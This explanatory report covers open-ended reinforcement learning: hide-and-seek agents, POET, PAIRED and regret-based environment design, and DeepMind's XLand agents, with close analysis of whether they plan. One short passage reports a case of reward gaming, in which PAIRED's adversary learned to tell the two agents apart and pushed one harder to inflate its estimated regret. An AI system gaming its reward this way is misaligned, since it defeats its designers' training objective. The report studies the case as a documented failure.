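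The sequence of strategies depended on the scale of training and the variety of arenas. The standard version used 64,000 short stretches of play for each weight update, and took 132 million games over 34 hours to reach the ramp-locking stage. Runs that used 16,000 stretches or fewer never reached it. When the team randomised the arena less, fewer strategies appeared, and hiders sometimes just carried a box around as a shield.

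The team also tried replacing the rivals with curiosity, by rewarding agents for reaching situations they had rarely seen. Agents moved the boxes a lot when the reward counted only box positions, but much less when it counted everything they could observe, because there were then so many trivial ways to find something new. The curiosity reward had to single out boxes before agents moved them much, whereas competing agents learned to use boxes without any such hint.

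The researchers tested whether the agents had learned anything general by training them further on each of five new tasks. They compared the results with those of agents that had first trained with a curiosity reward and agents that started from scratch.

- The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups at locking a box and returning to where they started, at locking boxes in a hidden order, and at placing boxes on marked spots.
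- They did slightly worse than the curious agents at remembering how many boxes had gone behind a wall on each side.
- When asked to build a shelter around a cylinder, they ended up no better than agents starting from scratch and learned slightly more slowly.

The shelter result is the most surprising, because these agents had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. The researchers suspect that the agents reused some of what they had learned to perceive, but that their skills were too closely tied to the original game to transfer. An agent that could work out what boxes do and use that knowledge for a new goal should have had a clear advantage. The test is not decisive, however, because the researchers reset the network's final layers before each task, which could have damaged any such ability.

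The slow discovery of each strategy also suggests that the agents did not reason their way to it. The seekers played about 75 million games against shelters before they used ramps reliably, so most of the searching happened in the base optimiser, which made small changes over many games, rather than in the agents as they played. Once the agents had learned a strategy, they might have used it with or without foresight, but nobody looked inside the networks to find out.

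*AgentGarten* (2026) returned to hide-and-seek with agents that could reason about what had happened and keep written notes on useful skills between rounds. One seeker carried a ramp over a wall. But these agents used a pretrained model that had already learned about objects and tools from internet data.

### Regret as a guide to useful tasks

POET's makers had to choose the limits of 50 and 300 points by hand, and the system discarded many of the courses it generated. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, wanted a single score that would lead a generator to useful environments. They chose regret, the difference between the best achievable score in an environment and the score the agent actually gets:

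regret = best achievable score − agent's score

Suppose an agent scores higher the sooner it reaches the exit of a maze, and zero if it never does. It currently does well in an easy maze and badly in a hard one, and a third maze has no route to the exit.

| Maze | Best achievable score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Hard | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

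A generator that maximizes difficulty picks the maze where the agent scores lowest, which is the impossible one. The agent cannot improve there, so the generator keeps picking it and the agent learns nothing. A generator that maximizes regret, the gap between a perfect agent's score and the agent's own, picks the hard maze, because even a perfect agent would score zero in the impossible one. When the agent's score in the hard maze reaches 0.65, against a perfect agent's 0.70, regret there falls to 0.05 and the generator has to find another maze.

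Ranking problems by regret also favors those that are slightly too hard for the agent. If the best achievable score on a slightly shorter maze is 0.80 and the agent again scores 0.10, the regret is 0.70, so the generator will choose that maze before the hard one.

Nobody knows the best achievable score in advance, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent, in a method called PAIRED. A network called the adversary builds a maze by placing the start, the goal and then one obstacle after another. The agent they want to train, called the protagonist, and the second agent, called the antagonist, each try the maze several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average. The adversary and the antagonist both receive this number as their reward, while the protagonist is trained to reduce it. An impossible maze earns the adversary nothing because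 both agents fail.

Dennis and colleagues proved what happens if this contest reaches an equilibrium, where the protagonist cannot gain by changing its policy and the other two cannot gain even by changing theirs together. The protagonist then has a minimax-regret policy, which means that its largest regret in any environment is as small as it can be:

minimise, over policies, the maximum, over environments, of regret

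They also proved that such a policy solves every solvable maze if two conditions hold. Some policy must be able to solve them all, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the differences in score among successes or among failures. A policy that solves every solvable maze always has regret smaller than that gap. Failing in even one results in regret at least as large as the gap, so a policy that fails in one cannot have the smallest possible maximum regret. Neither theorem guarantees that training will reach an equilibrium.

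PAIRED's mazes gradually became more complex, and its agents learned to solve longer ones. The researchers then tested the agents on hand-drawn mazes without further training. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents trained by an adversary that only tried to make mazes difficult and none for agents trained on random obstacles. In another, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of attempts and the others in none. These success rates are modest, but the agents had never trained on a hand-drawn maze.

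The paper also reports that PAIRED beat a stand-in for POET, and that the stand-in did about as well as training with random obstacles. Like POET, the stand-in used a population, with several adversaries and several agents, but its adversaries were still trained only to make mazes difficult. POET's filter would have removed impossible mazes, so the comparison is weak evidence about POET itself.

### Where regret goes wrong

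Minimax-regret training can stall even when the generator uses the exact regret. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show this with a T-shaped maze. The goal is at the left or right end, but the agent cannot see which. It gets 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one, so the best it can do is guess, for an average of 0. An agent that could see the goal would get 1, so the regret, which is the gap between the two, stays at 1 however long the agent trains. In ordinary mazes regret is at most 0.9, so the generator keeps producing T-mazes and the agent hardly ever practises on mazes where it could improve.

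This happened in the team's experiment, and something similar happened in a game with 64 levers, where the agent could sometimes see which lever was correct and sometimes had to guess for ten times the stakes. It trained almost entirely on guessing, and then failed even when it could see the correct lever. Beukman and colleagues fixed the problem by holding the agent's behaviour steady on the levels with the highest regret, then training it on levels it could tell apart from those. However, they designed their tests to bring out the fault, and say it had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. It should matter more in rich worlds, where agents often lack information they need.

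A more immediate problem is that regret is hard to measure. Many later systems dropped the antagonist and generated levels at random, replaying those where regret seemed high. They estimated regret by comparing the agent's results with its predictions of how well it would do. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) checked two common estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation simulator, from levels a trained agent never solved to those it always solved. The estimates tended to follow the agent's success rate rather than its regret. As a result, agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered.

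The theory itself held up better. Training went well when the researchers computed a close equivalent of true regret and used only solvable levels. For cases where this is impractical, they proposed choosing levels by p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of attempts that succeed. This score is zero for levels the agent always or never solves and highest for levels it solves half the time. Choosing levels this way produced more robust agents than the regret estimates did in several settings, including a simplified grid version of XLand, but it applies only to tasks with a clear success or failure. The method resembles POET's earlier rule of keeping courses that are neither too easy nor too hard.

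*TRACED* (2025) and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve the estimates of regret. Mead and colleagues point out that the usual estimates miss the hardest levels, partly because an agent has to do well on a level at least once before its estimate becomes high. They used mazes with a locked door, where only a few random layouts require the key. In large mazes, random generation rarely finds those layouts, so a generator that learns is needed.

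Generators that learn have usually done worse than random generation with replay. PAIRED's adversary places dozens of objects before it gets any reward, which makes it hard to tell which placements helped. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) found that PAIRED could compete if researchers carefully tuned a setting that keeps the adversary's choices varied. Mead and colleagues got better results by having the generator build each part of the maze only when the agent came close enough to see it, which let them reward each part separately.

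The adversary can also exploit the regret estimate. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected AI behaviour, describes a test in which PAIRED's adversary applied forces to a simulated robot's joints while it moved. The adversary apparently learned to tell which agent was in control, and pushed the protagonist harder than the antagonist. This raised the estimated regret without producing a useful task, and training failed. The researchers never established how the adversary told the two agents apart.

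### What the experiments took from evolution

The projects copied different parts of evolution, and none copied all the conditions at once.

| Evolutionary condition | POET | Hide-and-seek | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied and changing problems | Many courses, but only for walking | One game in random arenas | Many mazes, built to suit the agent |
| Adapting rivals | None | Yes | Only the adversary and its partner |
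| Selection by results | Yes, with copies of better walkers replacing worse ones | Yes, through reward | Yes, through reward |
| Learning within a lifetime | No, the walkers have no memory | Possible, since agents have memory, but not a focus of the tests | Possible, since agents have memory, but not a focus of the tests |
| Inheritance of learned behaviour | Copied weights | The same weights throughout | The same weights throughout |
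| Great length | Days of training, and the first version ran out of new courses | Six strategies, with no more expected | Not a focus of the tests |

In each case the agents started from random weights, with no human behaviour to imitate. Competition produced a long sequence of skills within a fixed game in hide-and-seek, and generated tasks did the same in POET without opponents. These results are successes for the ideas of Leibo and Clune. But the skills were closely tied to the game or terrain that produced them, and the hide-and-seek team thought its agents were unlikely to get beyond the six strategies.

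None of these experiments tested whether the agents planned. The tests for the agent in the ledge room would also work for the seekers if a ramp that is too low replaced the short board. Without such tests, it is unclear whether a seeker that fetches a ramp is planning or repeating a habit it learned over 100 million games.

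## How DeepMind built and trained agents in XLand, 2021

POET varied the terrain and hide-and-seek varied the opponents' behaviour, but the agents' goals stayed the same. In XLand, DeepMind generated new goals as well, so an agent might have to fetch a cube in one game and stay out of sight in the next. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes how DeepMind tried to train a single agent to play unfamiliar games of this kind at the first attempt.

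### Worlds, goals and co-players

Every task in XLand combines a world, a goal for each player, and the policies of the co-players, the other agents in the game. The world is a grid of tiles, with floors at different heights and ramps between them. It contains cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs, each black, purple or yellow. Players can carry these objects, which can also roll, fall and block the way. Each player also has one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other removes an object or a player for three seconds, then returns it to its starting position. A game has up to three players and lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of simulated time.

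The agent receives a small colour picture from its own position and its own goal in coded form, but not the other players' goals. It also does not receive its reward, so it has to infer from the picture whether it has succeeded.

The same goal can require different behaviour. Suppose a player has to hold either a purple sphere or a yellow one. If both are in plain view, it only has to walk to the nearer one. If walls hide them along the way, it has to remember the route. If a co-player takes the purple sphere, the player should go for the yellow one. If the co-player uses its gadget on anyone it sees, the player should stay out of sight or use its own gadget first.

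### How XLand builds a goal

The goals use only four relations: near, on, see and hold. Applied to particular players, objects and floors, these give 212 statements, such as "the purple sphere is near the opponent", each of which is true or false at any moment. Putting "not" in front reverses a statement. Statements joined by AND form an option, and options joined by OR form a goal. One example in the paper has these two options:

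- hold a purple sphere AND be near a yellow sphere, OR
- be near a yellow sphere AND see an opponent AND that opponent is not holding the yellow sphere.

The player gets a reward of 1 at every step in which all the statements in at least one option are true, and 0 otherwise. To score well, it has to reach such a state quickly and stay in it.

Any combination of AND, OR and NOT can be written in this form, though the result is sometimes longer. For example, "(A or B) and (C or D)" becomes four options, but the team limited its evaluation games to three options of up to three statements each. Goals depend only on the current state of the world, so they cannot require a player to touch two objects in a particular order.

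Stooke and colleagues describe how players' goals interact by listing the possible combinations of true and false statements. In one of their simplest games, player 1 has to hold the yellow sphere and player 2 has to be near the yellow pyramid, so there are four combinations.

| Player 1 holds the yellow sphere | Player 2 is near the yellow pyramid | Who scores |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nobody |
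| Yes | No | Player 1 |
| No | Yes | Player 2 |
| Yes | Yes | Both |

Exploration difficulty is the share of combinations in which nobody scores, which here is 1/4. Competitiveness is the share of the remaining combinations in which some players score and others do not. Only one player scores in two of the three remaining rows, so competitiveness is 2/3. Hide-and-seek has an exploration difficulty of 0 and a competitiveness of 1, because exactly one player scores, depending on whether the seeker sees the hider. When both players have the same goal, competitiveness is 0.

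These numbers describe the logic of a game and are a poor guide to how hard it is to play. All four rows count equally, but a player that moves at random will hardly ever pick up the sphere, so in practice the first row is much more common than the last. The team mainly used the numbers to control which games it produced. Random combinations of statements almost never give a fully competitive game, so the generator starts with a random game and makes small changes to the goals until the game is close to a chosen level of competitiveness.

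### A huge number of similar games

Stooke and colleagues estimate that a nine-by-nine grid allows more than 10^16 layouts. They count rotations and reflections of a layout as the same layout, and leave out those where less than half of the world is properly connected.

The number of possible games is larger still. A goal with three options of three statements each has nine places to fill from about 200 statements, so there are 200^9, or about 5 × 10^20, ways to write one even without using "not". Many of these mean the same thing because the order of the options doesn't matter, but DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) counts more than 10^18 distinct goals. A two-player game needs two goals, which roughly squares the number, and the paper's figure is more than 10^37 games. According to the paper, each agent in the final generation played only about 700,000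 of these games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million different tasks.

A large number of games can still contain few kinds of problem. Swapping purple and yellow spheres throughout a game counts as making a new one, but the new game takes the same skills to play. Rearranging the three colours within each of the three shapes that appear in goals can turn one game into as many as 216. The team recoloured games because generating a game with chosen properties was slow and recolouring a finished one was quick. It also kept recoloured copies of test games out of training, so an agent could not have practised a test game in other colours.

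Apart from colour, every game involves moving, looking, carrying and using a gadget under the same physics. Nothing in XLand breaks, burns or combines with anything else. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a later version, XLand 2.0, with extra rules for how the world changes. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), AI models wrote the environments as code so that people would not have to fix the range of tasks in advance.

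How strongly XLand should favour planning depends partly on how its diversity is counted. In the model from Hubinger and colleagues, only situations that need their own policy count, and they admit that counting them is ambiguous. For example, it is unclear whether an environment with the same broad features everywhere but random details is more diverse than one with two distinct categories and little variation within each. XLand is closer to the first kind, so its 10^37 games may amount to only a modest number of situations in the model. Their argument from brevity gives more reason to expect planning, because it implies that search is favoured most where details vary widely but broad features stay the same, as in chess and Go. XLand fits that description well.

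### Learning from reward, with a module that compares options

The training had several loops that ran at different speeds. The fastest was ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusted an agent's weights every few seconds. Each agent trained on about 50,000 steps of experience per second, using eight of Google's specialised chips.

The agent's network contains a memory that processes what the agent sees but does not receive the goal. A goal-attention module then uses the goal to pick out what is relevant. Suppose the goal is to put the black pyramid on the orange floor or near the yellow sphere. For each option, the module predicts how much reward the agent would collect if that option were its entire goal. It also predicts the reward for the full goal. If the sphere comes into view and the prediction for the sphere option rises above the others, the module gives most weight to the internal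 state for that option, and the agent acts largely as though that option were its entire goal.

This design is based on a simple theorem. The best achievable score on a goal with several options is at least as high as on any one of them, because a player can ignore the rest. The designers built this fact into the network and added training signals that push its predictions to be consistent with it. They also trained the network to predict which of the statements in its goal were true at each moment.

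The module makes it harder to tell whether an XLand agent has learned to plan. The designers supplied the list of options and the step that compares them, while training supplied the predictions being compared. An agent that drops one option for a better one therefore hasn't necessarily learned to weigh alternatives. Each prediction is a single number for a whole option and doesn't represent which actions would lead where, so the module isn't planning even when it chooses well. An agent could still learn to plan how to carry out an option, but only elsewhere in the network.

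### Choosing tasks an agent can learn from

Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, so the team used dynamic task generation, which proposes tasks and filters them. Before training on a task, the agent plays it ten times without learning, and so does a control player that takes random actions. The task then has to satisfy three rules.

The table applies the paper's example thresholds for these rules to an invented task with a maximum score of 900. The random player scores 0 eight times, 3 once and 5 once, and the agent scores between 8 and 110.

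| Rule | Example threshold | Result for this task |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has not mastered the task | It scores above 450 in fewer than 10% of attempts | Its best score is 110, so the task passes |
| The agent can already do something useful | It beats the random player by more than 2 points in more than 90% of attempts | Its worst score, 8, beats the random player's best, 5, by 3 points, so the task passes |
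| Random actions are not enough | The random player averages below 5 | It averages 0.8, so the task passes |

The agent would train on this task. With ten attempts, "more than 90%" means all ten and "fewer than 10%" means none. The filter would have rejected the task as too hard if the agent had failed completely in one attempt, and it will reject the task as too easy if the agent later improves and scores 460 once in ten attempts.

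Each agent in XLand had its own thresholds, which changed during training, whereas POET's limits were fixed. The mix of tasks also shifted as agents improved. From the third generation on, the filter let through stronger co-players, more competitive games, goals with fewer options, and tasks in which more had to change before the agent could score. These trends came from applying the same rules to better agents, without anyone programming them.

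The filter checks only difficulty, so it would keep accepting the same kind of task in new layouts as long as the agent neither mastered it nor failed. *OMNI* (2023) makes this criticism of a related method, which favours tasks where the agent is making progress. That method can end up selecting "endless variations of uninteresting tasks".

### Selection among agents

Thresholds that suit a beginner may stall a stronger agent, so the team tuned them with population-based training. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method for adjusting the settings of a training run, such as how far each update moves the weights. Several networks train side by side with different settings. Periodically, the method replaces the weights and settings of a network that is doing badly with those of a better one, changes the settings slightly,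 and continues training. The settings can therefore change during training, and most of the computing goes to networks that are doing well.

DeepMind's team needed a way to tell which of two XLand agents was better. An easy game can yield hundreds of points and a hard one only a few, so instead of averaging rewards, the team divided an agent's score on each goal by the score of the best mixture of agents trained so far. A result of 1 means the agent matched the best known play, which may be far from perfect. The team also couldn't compare agents by their worst task, because some tasks are impossible and every agent gets zero on them. It instead sorted each agent's results from worst to best and took the values at each percentile from 0 to 50. One agent counts as better only if it does at least as well at every one of these percentiles and better at one or more.

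In an invented example with ten games, a specialist scores 1 on four games and 0 on six, while a generalist scores 0.3 on all ten. The specialist has the higher average, 0.4 against 0.3, but the generalist is better by this measure because it scores 0.3 at every percentile up to the 50th, where the specialist scores 0. Stopping at the 50th percentile prevents an agent from making up for failure on most games by excelling at a few. If the specialist had scored 1 on six games, neither agent would count as better, because the specialist would lead at the 50th percentile and trail at the 10th.

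Every 100 million steps, or about half an hour of training, the team compared agents' results at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles. If one agent matched or beat another at all three, and the sum of its three results was more than 1% higher, the weaker agent could copy its weights, settings and current training tasks. Each setting then had a 50% chance of a small mutation. For instance, the learning rate went up or down by a factor of 1.2.

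### Generations and self reward-play

The slowest loop lasted days. After one population had trained for a while, the team started a new one and had its agents imitate the best agent from the old one. For the first 4 billion steps, which took about 22 hours, an extra training signal pushed each new agent to choose actions with the same probabilities as this teacher. The signal switched off whenever the new agent was already earning reward, since its purpose was to help the agent start finding rewards. After those 4 billion steps, the agent learned from its own rewards alone. The teacher also joined the new generation's games as a co-player.

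The team trained five generations, and changed the reward along the way. A beginner in XLand has a good reason not to touch anything. It cannot see its reward, so if it happens to be in a rewarding state, moving an object might end it. To encourage exploration, the first two generations used self reward-play, in which the agent earns a reward for reaching its goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again:

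reward at this step = |goal met now − goal met one step ago|

where "goal met" is 1 or 0. An agent whose goal is to have a sphere near a cube earns a point for bringing them together, another for separating them, and so on. It learns to change things quickly and in both directions, and that is useful practice for almost any goal.

During these two generations, the team selected agents by participation, the share of tasks in which an agent gets at least one step of reward. Self reward-play improves participation but hurts final performance, because an agent that keeps undoing its success scores little under the normal rules. The team therefore returned to the ordinary reward and the percentile measure for generations three to five, whose agents first learned from teachers that could already find rewards.

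### How the loops compare with evolution

Stooke and colleagues describe the process that produced XLand's base worlds as an example of Clune's AI-generating algorithms, though they do not present XLand as a copy of evolution. The process began with an open room and an agent that had to find a yellow object. It repeatedly altered an existing world and kept the result if the agent succeeded at least once but in fewer than half of 100 attempts. Over time the worlds acquired long routes, forks and narrow paths. A 2022 workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, drew the comparison with evolution more directly. Its description attributed human intelligence to processes that "co-evolve agents and their environments", and its invited speakers included an XLand author.

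Each loop has a rough counterpart in nature.

| Part of the training | Timescale | Natural counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Seconds | Learning during a life | Other agents can copy everything an agent has learned |
| Task filter | Hours | Surroundings that change as species adapt | The filter keeps tasks at a learnable level |
| Population-based training | Hours | Natural selection | Designers define fitness, and mutations change only a few settings |
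| Generations | Days | Young animals learning from older ones | All the new agents imitate one chosen teacher |

Which part of XLand's training corresponds to natural selection depends on what counts as an agent's lifetime. If a lifetime is the whole training run, the closest match is population-based training. If it is a single two-minute game, after which the agent's memory resets, the closest match is gradient descent, which shapes agents from one lifetime to the next. Hubinger and colleagues use this second comparison, and it fits XLand better because gradient descent makes nearly all the changes to the weights. Unlike genetic mutation, however, gradient descent does not change them blindly.

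Population-based training differs from natural selection in what agents inherit. Jaderberg and colleagues liken it to Lamarckian algorithms, named after the biologist who thought animals could pass on traits they acquired during their lives. When one XLand agent replaces another, it passes on its trained weights unchanged, and mutations affect only settings such as the filter's thresholds.

General ability was also never a target of natural selection, whereas the percentile measure explicitly rewards it. Measuring participation partly avoids the problem with Clune's IQ test for bacteria, where every candidate scores zero, because an agent needs a reward on only one of 900 steps to count as participating.

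XLand agents also receive their goals as an input that specifies exactly what will earn a reward, and their goal-attention module processes the alternative ways of meeting a goal separately. Animals had to evolve their own drives, so XLand agents start with some of the structure that in animals came from evolution.

Rivals adapt less in XLand than in hide-and-seek. An agent's co-players come from earlier generations and do not learn while it trains, so it can find a weakness in them without facing a response until the next generation. Training is also short compared with evolution. A final-generation agent trains for 200 billion steps, or about 850 years of simulated experience at 900 steps per two minutes.

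### Which ingredients mattered

To find out what each part of the method contributed, the team removed parts and trained again. In the early stage, the full method reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps. Participation fell each time the team removed another part, first the task filter, then one detail of self reward-play, then self reward-play itself. With all three removed, the agents learned nothing useful.

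A later experiment resembled the third generation and ran for 20 billion steps. The team compared agents by their 10th-percentile results, which reflect how well each agent does on its weaker tasks.

| Change to the full method | Approximate loss in performance |
|---|---|
| Remove population-based training | 20% |
| Also remove the goal-attention module | A further 30% |
| Remove only dynamic task generation | 65% |

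The 20% and 30% losses are cumulative, because the agents without the goal-attention module also had no population-based training. Together the two changes lowered the score by between 44% and 50%, depending on whether the further 30% is measured from the reduced score or the original one. Removing only dynamic task generation lowered it more than both changes together. The choice of training tasks therefore mattered most in this test, and the hand-designed goal-attention module apparently contributed more than population-based training.

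The 20% figure probably understates the effect of selection. Instead of using population-based training, the team trained eight agents with different settings and reported the best one, so some selection remained. Population-based training also tunes the task filter, so part of its benefit depends on having one.

The team tested whether training in generations helped by continuing to train the fourth generation alongside the fifth. The fifth overtook the fourth with the same additional training time, so starting again with a teacher worked better than training for longer. No experiment removed the co-players or greatly reduced the range of games, so the ablations cannot show how much either contributed to the agents' abilities.

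## What the XLand agents could and could not do

Stooke and colleagues tested the final agent on 11,746 tasks, pairing each of 1,678 combinations of a world and a game with each of seven co-players. The co-players ranged from a player that never moves to agents from earlier in the project. None of the worlds or games had appeared in training, even in other colours. The test was zero-shot, meaning the agent got no extra training on a task before the team scored it.

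The agent earned some reward in 95% of the tasks. The team examined the tasks where it never scored and concluded that a human could not have scored in them either. All but one required a co-player to hold an object or stand on a particular floor, so the agent could score only if the co-player happened to do so. In the remaining task, a rare physics bug had put the object out of reach.

### What the scores measure

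Earning some reward is a low standard, because an agent needs to succeed for only one of 900 steps, or about 0.13 seconds. An agent that wandered past the right object by accident would pass.

The team also measured competence with the percentile scores it had used to select agents, this time relative to a fixed set of older agents. The final agent reached 82% at the 10th percentile, so on about nine goals in ten it got at least 82% of the score of the best mixture of those older agents. Comparing the final agent with the best second-generation agent shows how little we can learn from the looser standard.

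| Measure | Generation 2 | Generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with some reward | 91% | 95% |
| Score at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median score | 79% | 112% |

The second-generation agent, which had just finished self reward-play, earned some reward in almost as many tasks as the final agent but was far less competent.

A median of 112% is possible because scores are measured against other agents' play, not perfect play. Suppose the best mixture of older agents meets a goal for 200 of the 900 steps and the new agent meets it for 224. The new agent gets 112%, even if a perfect player would manage 800. For the same reason, the scores are a poor guide to which games the agent found easy. It did best, relative to the older agents, in highly competitive games and in games with only one way to score, but that could be because the older agents were especially bad at them.

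The team's 42 handmade tasks give a more absolute measure. The agent averaged 585 points out of a possible 900, which is at least 65% of what a perfect player could get. Some tasks are trivial, including one that rewards the agent for staying where it starts, but others require skill. In one, the agent has to keep a sphere from rolling to the bottom of a slope without holding it. The fourth-generation agent lifted the sphere and dropped it, scoring only while it fell. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body, often trapping it against a wall for the rest of the game.

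The agent also did well on a memory test. It saw a yellow cube on one side and a black cube on the other, then had to choose a path that took both out of sight. It reached the target whichever colour the team chose.

### Three behaviours that resemble planning

In one of three games that Stooke and colleagues describe in detail, the agent could score in three ways, two of which were putting a black pyramid on an orange floor and putting it near a yellow sphere. At first the agent could see the pyramid and the floor but not the sphere, which was behind it, so it picked up the pyramid and looked for a way to the floor. After about 2.5 seconds it saw the sphere. Its predicted reward for the sphere option jumped, and it took the pyramid to the sphere instead. The researchers say this hints at "intentional decisions" about which option to pursue.

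The designers had built the comparison between options into the network, so a simpler explanation is that the agent had only learned that a visible sphere usually means a quick reward. A harder test would put the sphere in plain view but make the route to it much longer than the route to the floor. An agent that plans would keep heading for the floor, while one that reacts to the sight of the sphere would switch to the sphere.

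Another game closely resembles the ledge room. The agent had to get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor, but there was no ramp. It had never faced this in training, because the generator always connected the floors. It moved around a block, apparently looking for a ramp, and then started throwing objects about. Around five seconds into the game, a slab landed partly on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab with its gadget, walked up it and reached the pyramid.

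The agent's prediction of future reward rose sharply when it saw the frozen slab leading towards the pyramid. The paper takes this as a sign that the agent understood it had found a solution. The paper explains the throwing more tentatively. The agent may have been looking for a ramp hidden under the objects, or it may have had a habit of moving objects around whenever it did not know what to do.

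Such a habit would explain most of what happened. The prediction rose only after the slab had landed, so it is evidence that the agent recognised a ramp, but not that it meant to build one. The habit could also have come from self reward-play in the first two generations and passed to later ones through imitation. Freezing the slab is harder to explain this way, because the agent did it before the prediction rose, and it made the climb possible. But an agent could learn to freeze objects that land in certain positions without foreseeing what it would do next.

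DeepMind's announcement shows agents using objects to reach the pyramid in several ways, so the success was not a fluke. But agents did not succeed reliably on similar tasks. The agent never scored in one of the paper's hand-made tasks, which requires using objects to reach a target on a higher floor.

In the last of the three games, the agent must put a black cube and a yellow cube each near a purple one but not near each other. "Near" means within a metre, so the solution is to put the purple cube in the middle with the others on opposite sides. A planner could work this out before touching anything. The agent pushed the cubes together, looked at them after about 10 seconds, and then kept rearranging them. At about 50 seconds it found an arrangement that worked by chance, looked at the cubes again and left them alone.

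Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent experiments in this way when it can't solve a task by understanding it. The agent does need some skill to stop at the right moment without seeing its reward, though its training in predicting which statements in its goal were true would have helped.

It is also unclear whether the agent learned from its failed arrangements or just moved cubes at random until the picture matched the goal. An agent that learned would avoid repeating failed arrangements, while moving cubes at random requires no memory of earlier attempts. The paper does not test which the agent was doing.

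DeepMind called the behaviours "heuristic" in its announcement, saying that the agents' intentions were difficult to pinpoint and that the behaviours often looked accidental even though they occurred consistently. The paper also uses the word "heuristic", so its claim to have produced "generally capable" agents is not a claim that they plan.

### Where the agents failed

The agent never scored in six of the 42 hand-made tasks. Three required it to steer another player, and two required it to use objects to climb or to cross a gap. In the sixth, it could see the target cube but had to take an indirect route to reach it. It did score in a similar task where the target was a floor.

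In the gap tasks, the target is on the far side of a chasm, and anything that falls in cannot get out. A planner that understood this would build a way across before going near the edge. The agent scored when the gap was small, but when it was wider, the agent fell in and was stuck for the rest of the game. Stooke and colleagues suggest that agents assume they cannot get trapped, since no training world had an inescapable area. The failure is only weak evidence that the agent does not plan. A planner could make the same mistake if it wrongly predicted that it could climb out, and the agent could not learn from a fall because its memory was wiped after every game.

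The ramp failures are more informative. The agent sometimes made one ramp, but failed in tasks that required several ramps to climb a series of floors. An agent that builds ramps on purpose should be able to build another on the next floor, while one that relies on lucky throws will rarely succeed twice. With a one-in-five chance of making each ramp, for example, it would make three in a row only once in 125 games.

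In one task, the co-player always tries to stay near the agent, and the agent scores when the co-player is on a particular floor. A planner would notice that the co-player follows it and would walk to that floor. The agent cannot see the co-player's goal, so it would have to move in different directions and watch how the co-player responds. It never did this, although it did experiment with cubes. It probably had little practice, because most co-players can't be led anywhere, and the task filter would have rejected games in which the agent did no better than a random player.

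The agent also missed an easy solution in a game based on rock-paper-scissors. Each player can hold a yellow, purple or black sphere, and each colour beats one of the others. The co-player always went for yellow. The agent's goal specified that purple beats yellow, so it could have won by holding purple, without fighting over a sphere. The fifth-generation agent instead stole the yellow sphere and struggled to keep it. This worked, but an agent that compared its three options should have gone for purple unless it was much harder to reach.

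### Half an hour of extra training

The team then trained the agent further on some of the hand-made tasks, one at a time. Each run lasted 100 million steps and took about 30 minutes. For comparison, the team trained new agents from random weights for the same number of steps.

| Agent | Average share of the 900-point maximum |
|---|---|
| New agent, trained only on the task | 9% |
| XLand agent, no extra training | 39% |
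| XLand agent, after extra training | 77% |

These percentages are minimums for how close each agent came to perfect play, because even a perfect player needs time to reach the objects and cannot score 900. The new agents earned no reward on most of the tasks. XLand training had therefore taught something useful for learning new tasks, a clearer success than OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents had in their transfer tests.

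The paper also reports an average improvement of 340%, which seems to conflict with a rise from 39% to 77%. The 340% is probably the average of each task's percentage gain, so tasks with low starting scores have a large effect on it. If one task goes from 20 points to 200 and another from 600 to 720, the gains are 900% and 20%, which average 460%, although total points rise by less than half.

One of the tasks was the easier version of the task about following, in which the agent had never scored. After extra training, the agent consistently led the co-player to the target floor. Its network could evidently produce the right behaviour, but the agent had not worked it out during a game.

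Thirty minutes also understates how long the agent took to learn, because in that time it played a hundred million steps, which is about 111,000 games, or five months of continuous play at normal speed. Gradient descent was changing the weights throughout, so the result is not evidence of learning within a lifetime.

### What the network represented

The team recorded the network's internal activity at 180,000 moments during test games to find out what information it contained. They sorted these moments into 900 groups with similar activity, then checked whether facts about the game matched the groups. For example, if the agent was holding an object in nearly all the moments in some groups and hardly any in others, the network's activity must carry information about holding. The team counted a fact as present if they could use the groups to guess whether it was true with at least 80% accuracy,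 giving equal weight to moments when it was true and when it was false.

By this standard, the network represented whether it was early in the game, whether the agent was holding something, whether it was currently earning a reward, and whether a reward was one change away or several. But the team could not find an accurate representation of every statement in the goal, including those in options the agent was not pursuing. It concluded that the agent attends mainly to its current option. This is some evidence against the agent carefully comparing all its options, but the method was coarse and could easily have missed information.

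All of these facts are about the present. The team did find a signal for high expected reward, but an agent can predict that a situation is promising without predicting what will happen in it. Nobody checked whether the network represented where a slab would land if the agent threw it, or which route the agent would take next. The team also did not alter the network's activity to see whether the agent's behaviour changed. The analysis therefore does not show whether the agents had plans or a world model.

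### Changing the goal during a game

In training, an agent's goal stayed the same throughout each game. To test whether the agent could cope with a change of goal, the team extended 500 simple test games from the usual two minutes to three. The agent had one goal for the first minute and a different one for the remaining two. Its score was almost exactly the same as when the team wiped its memory at the moment of the change.

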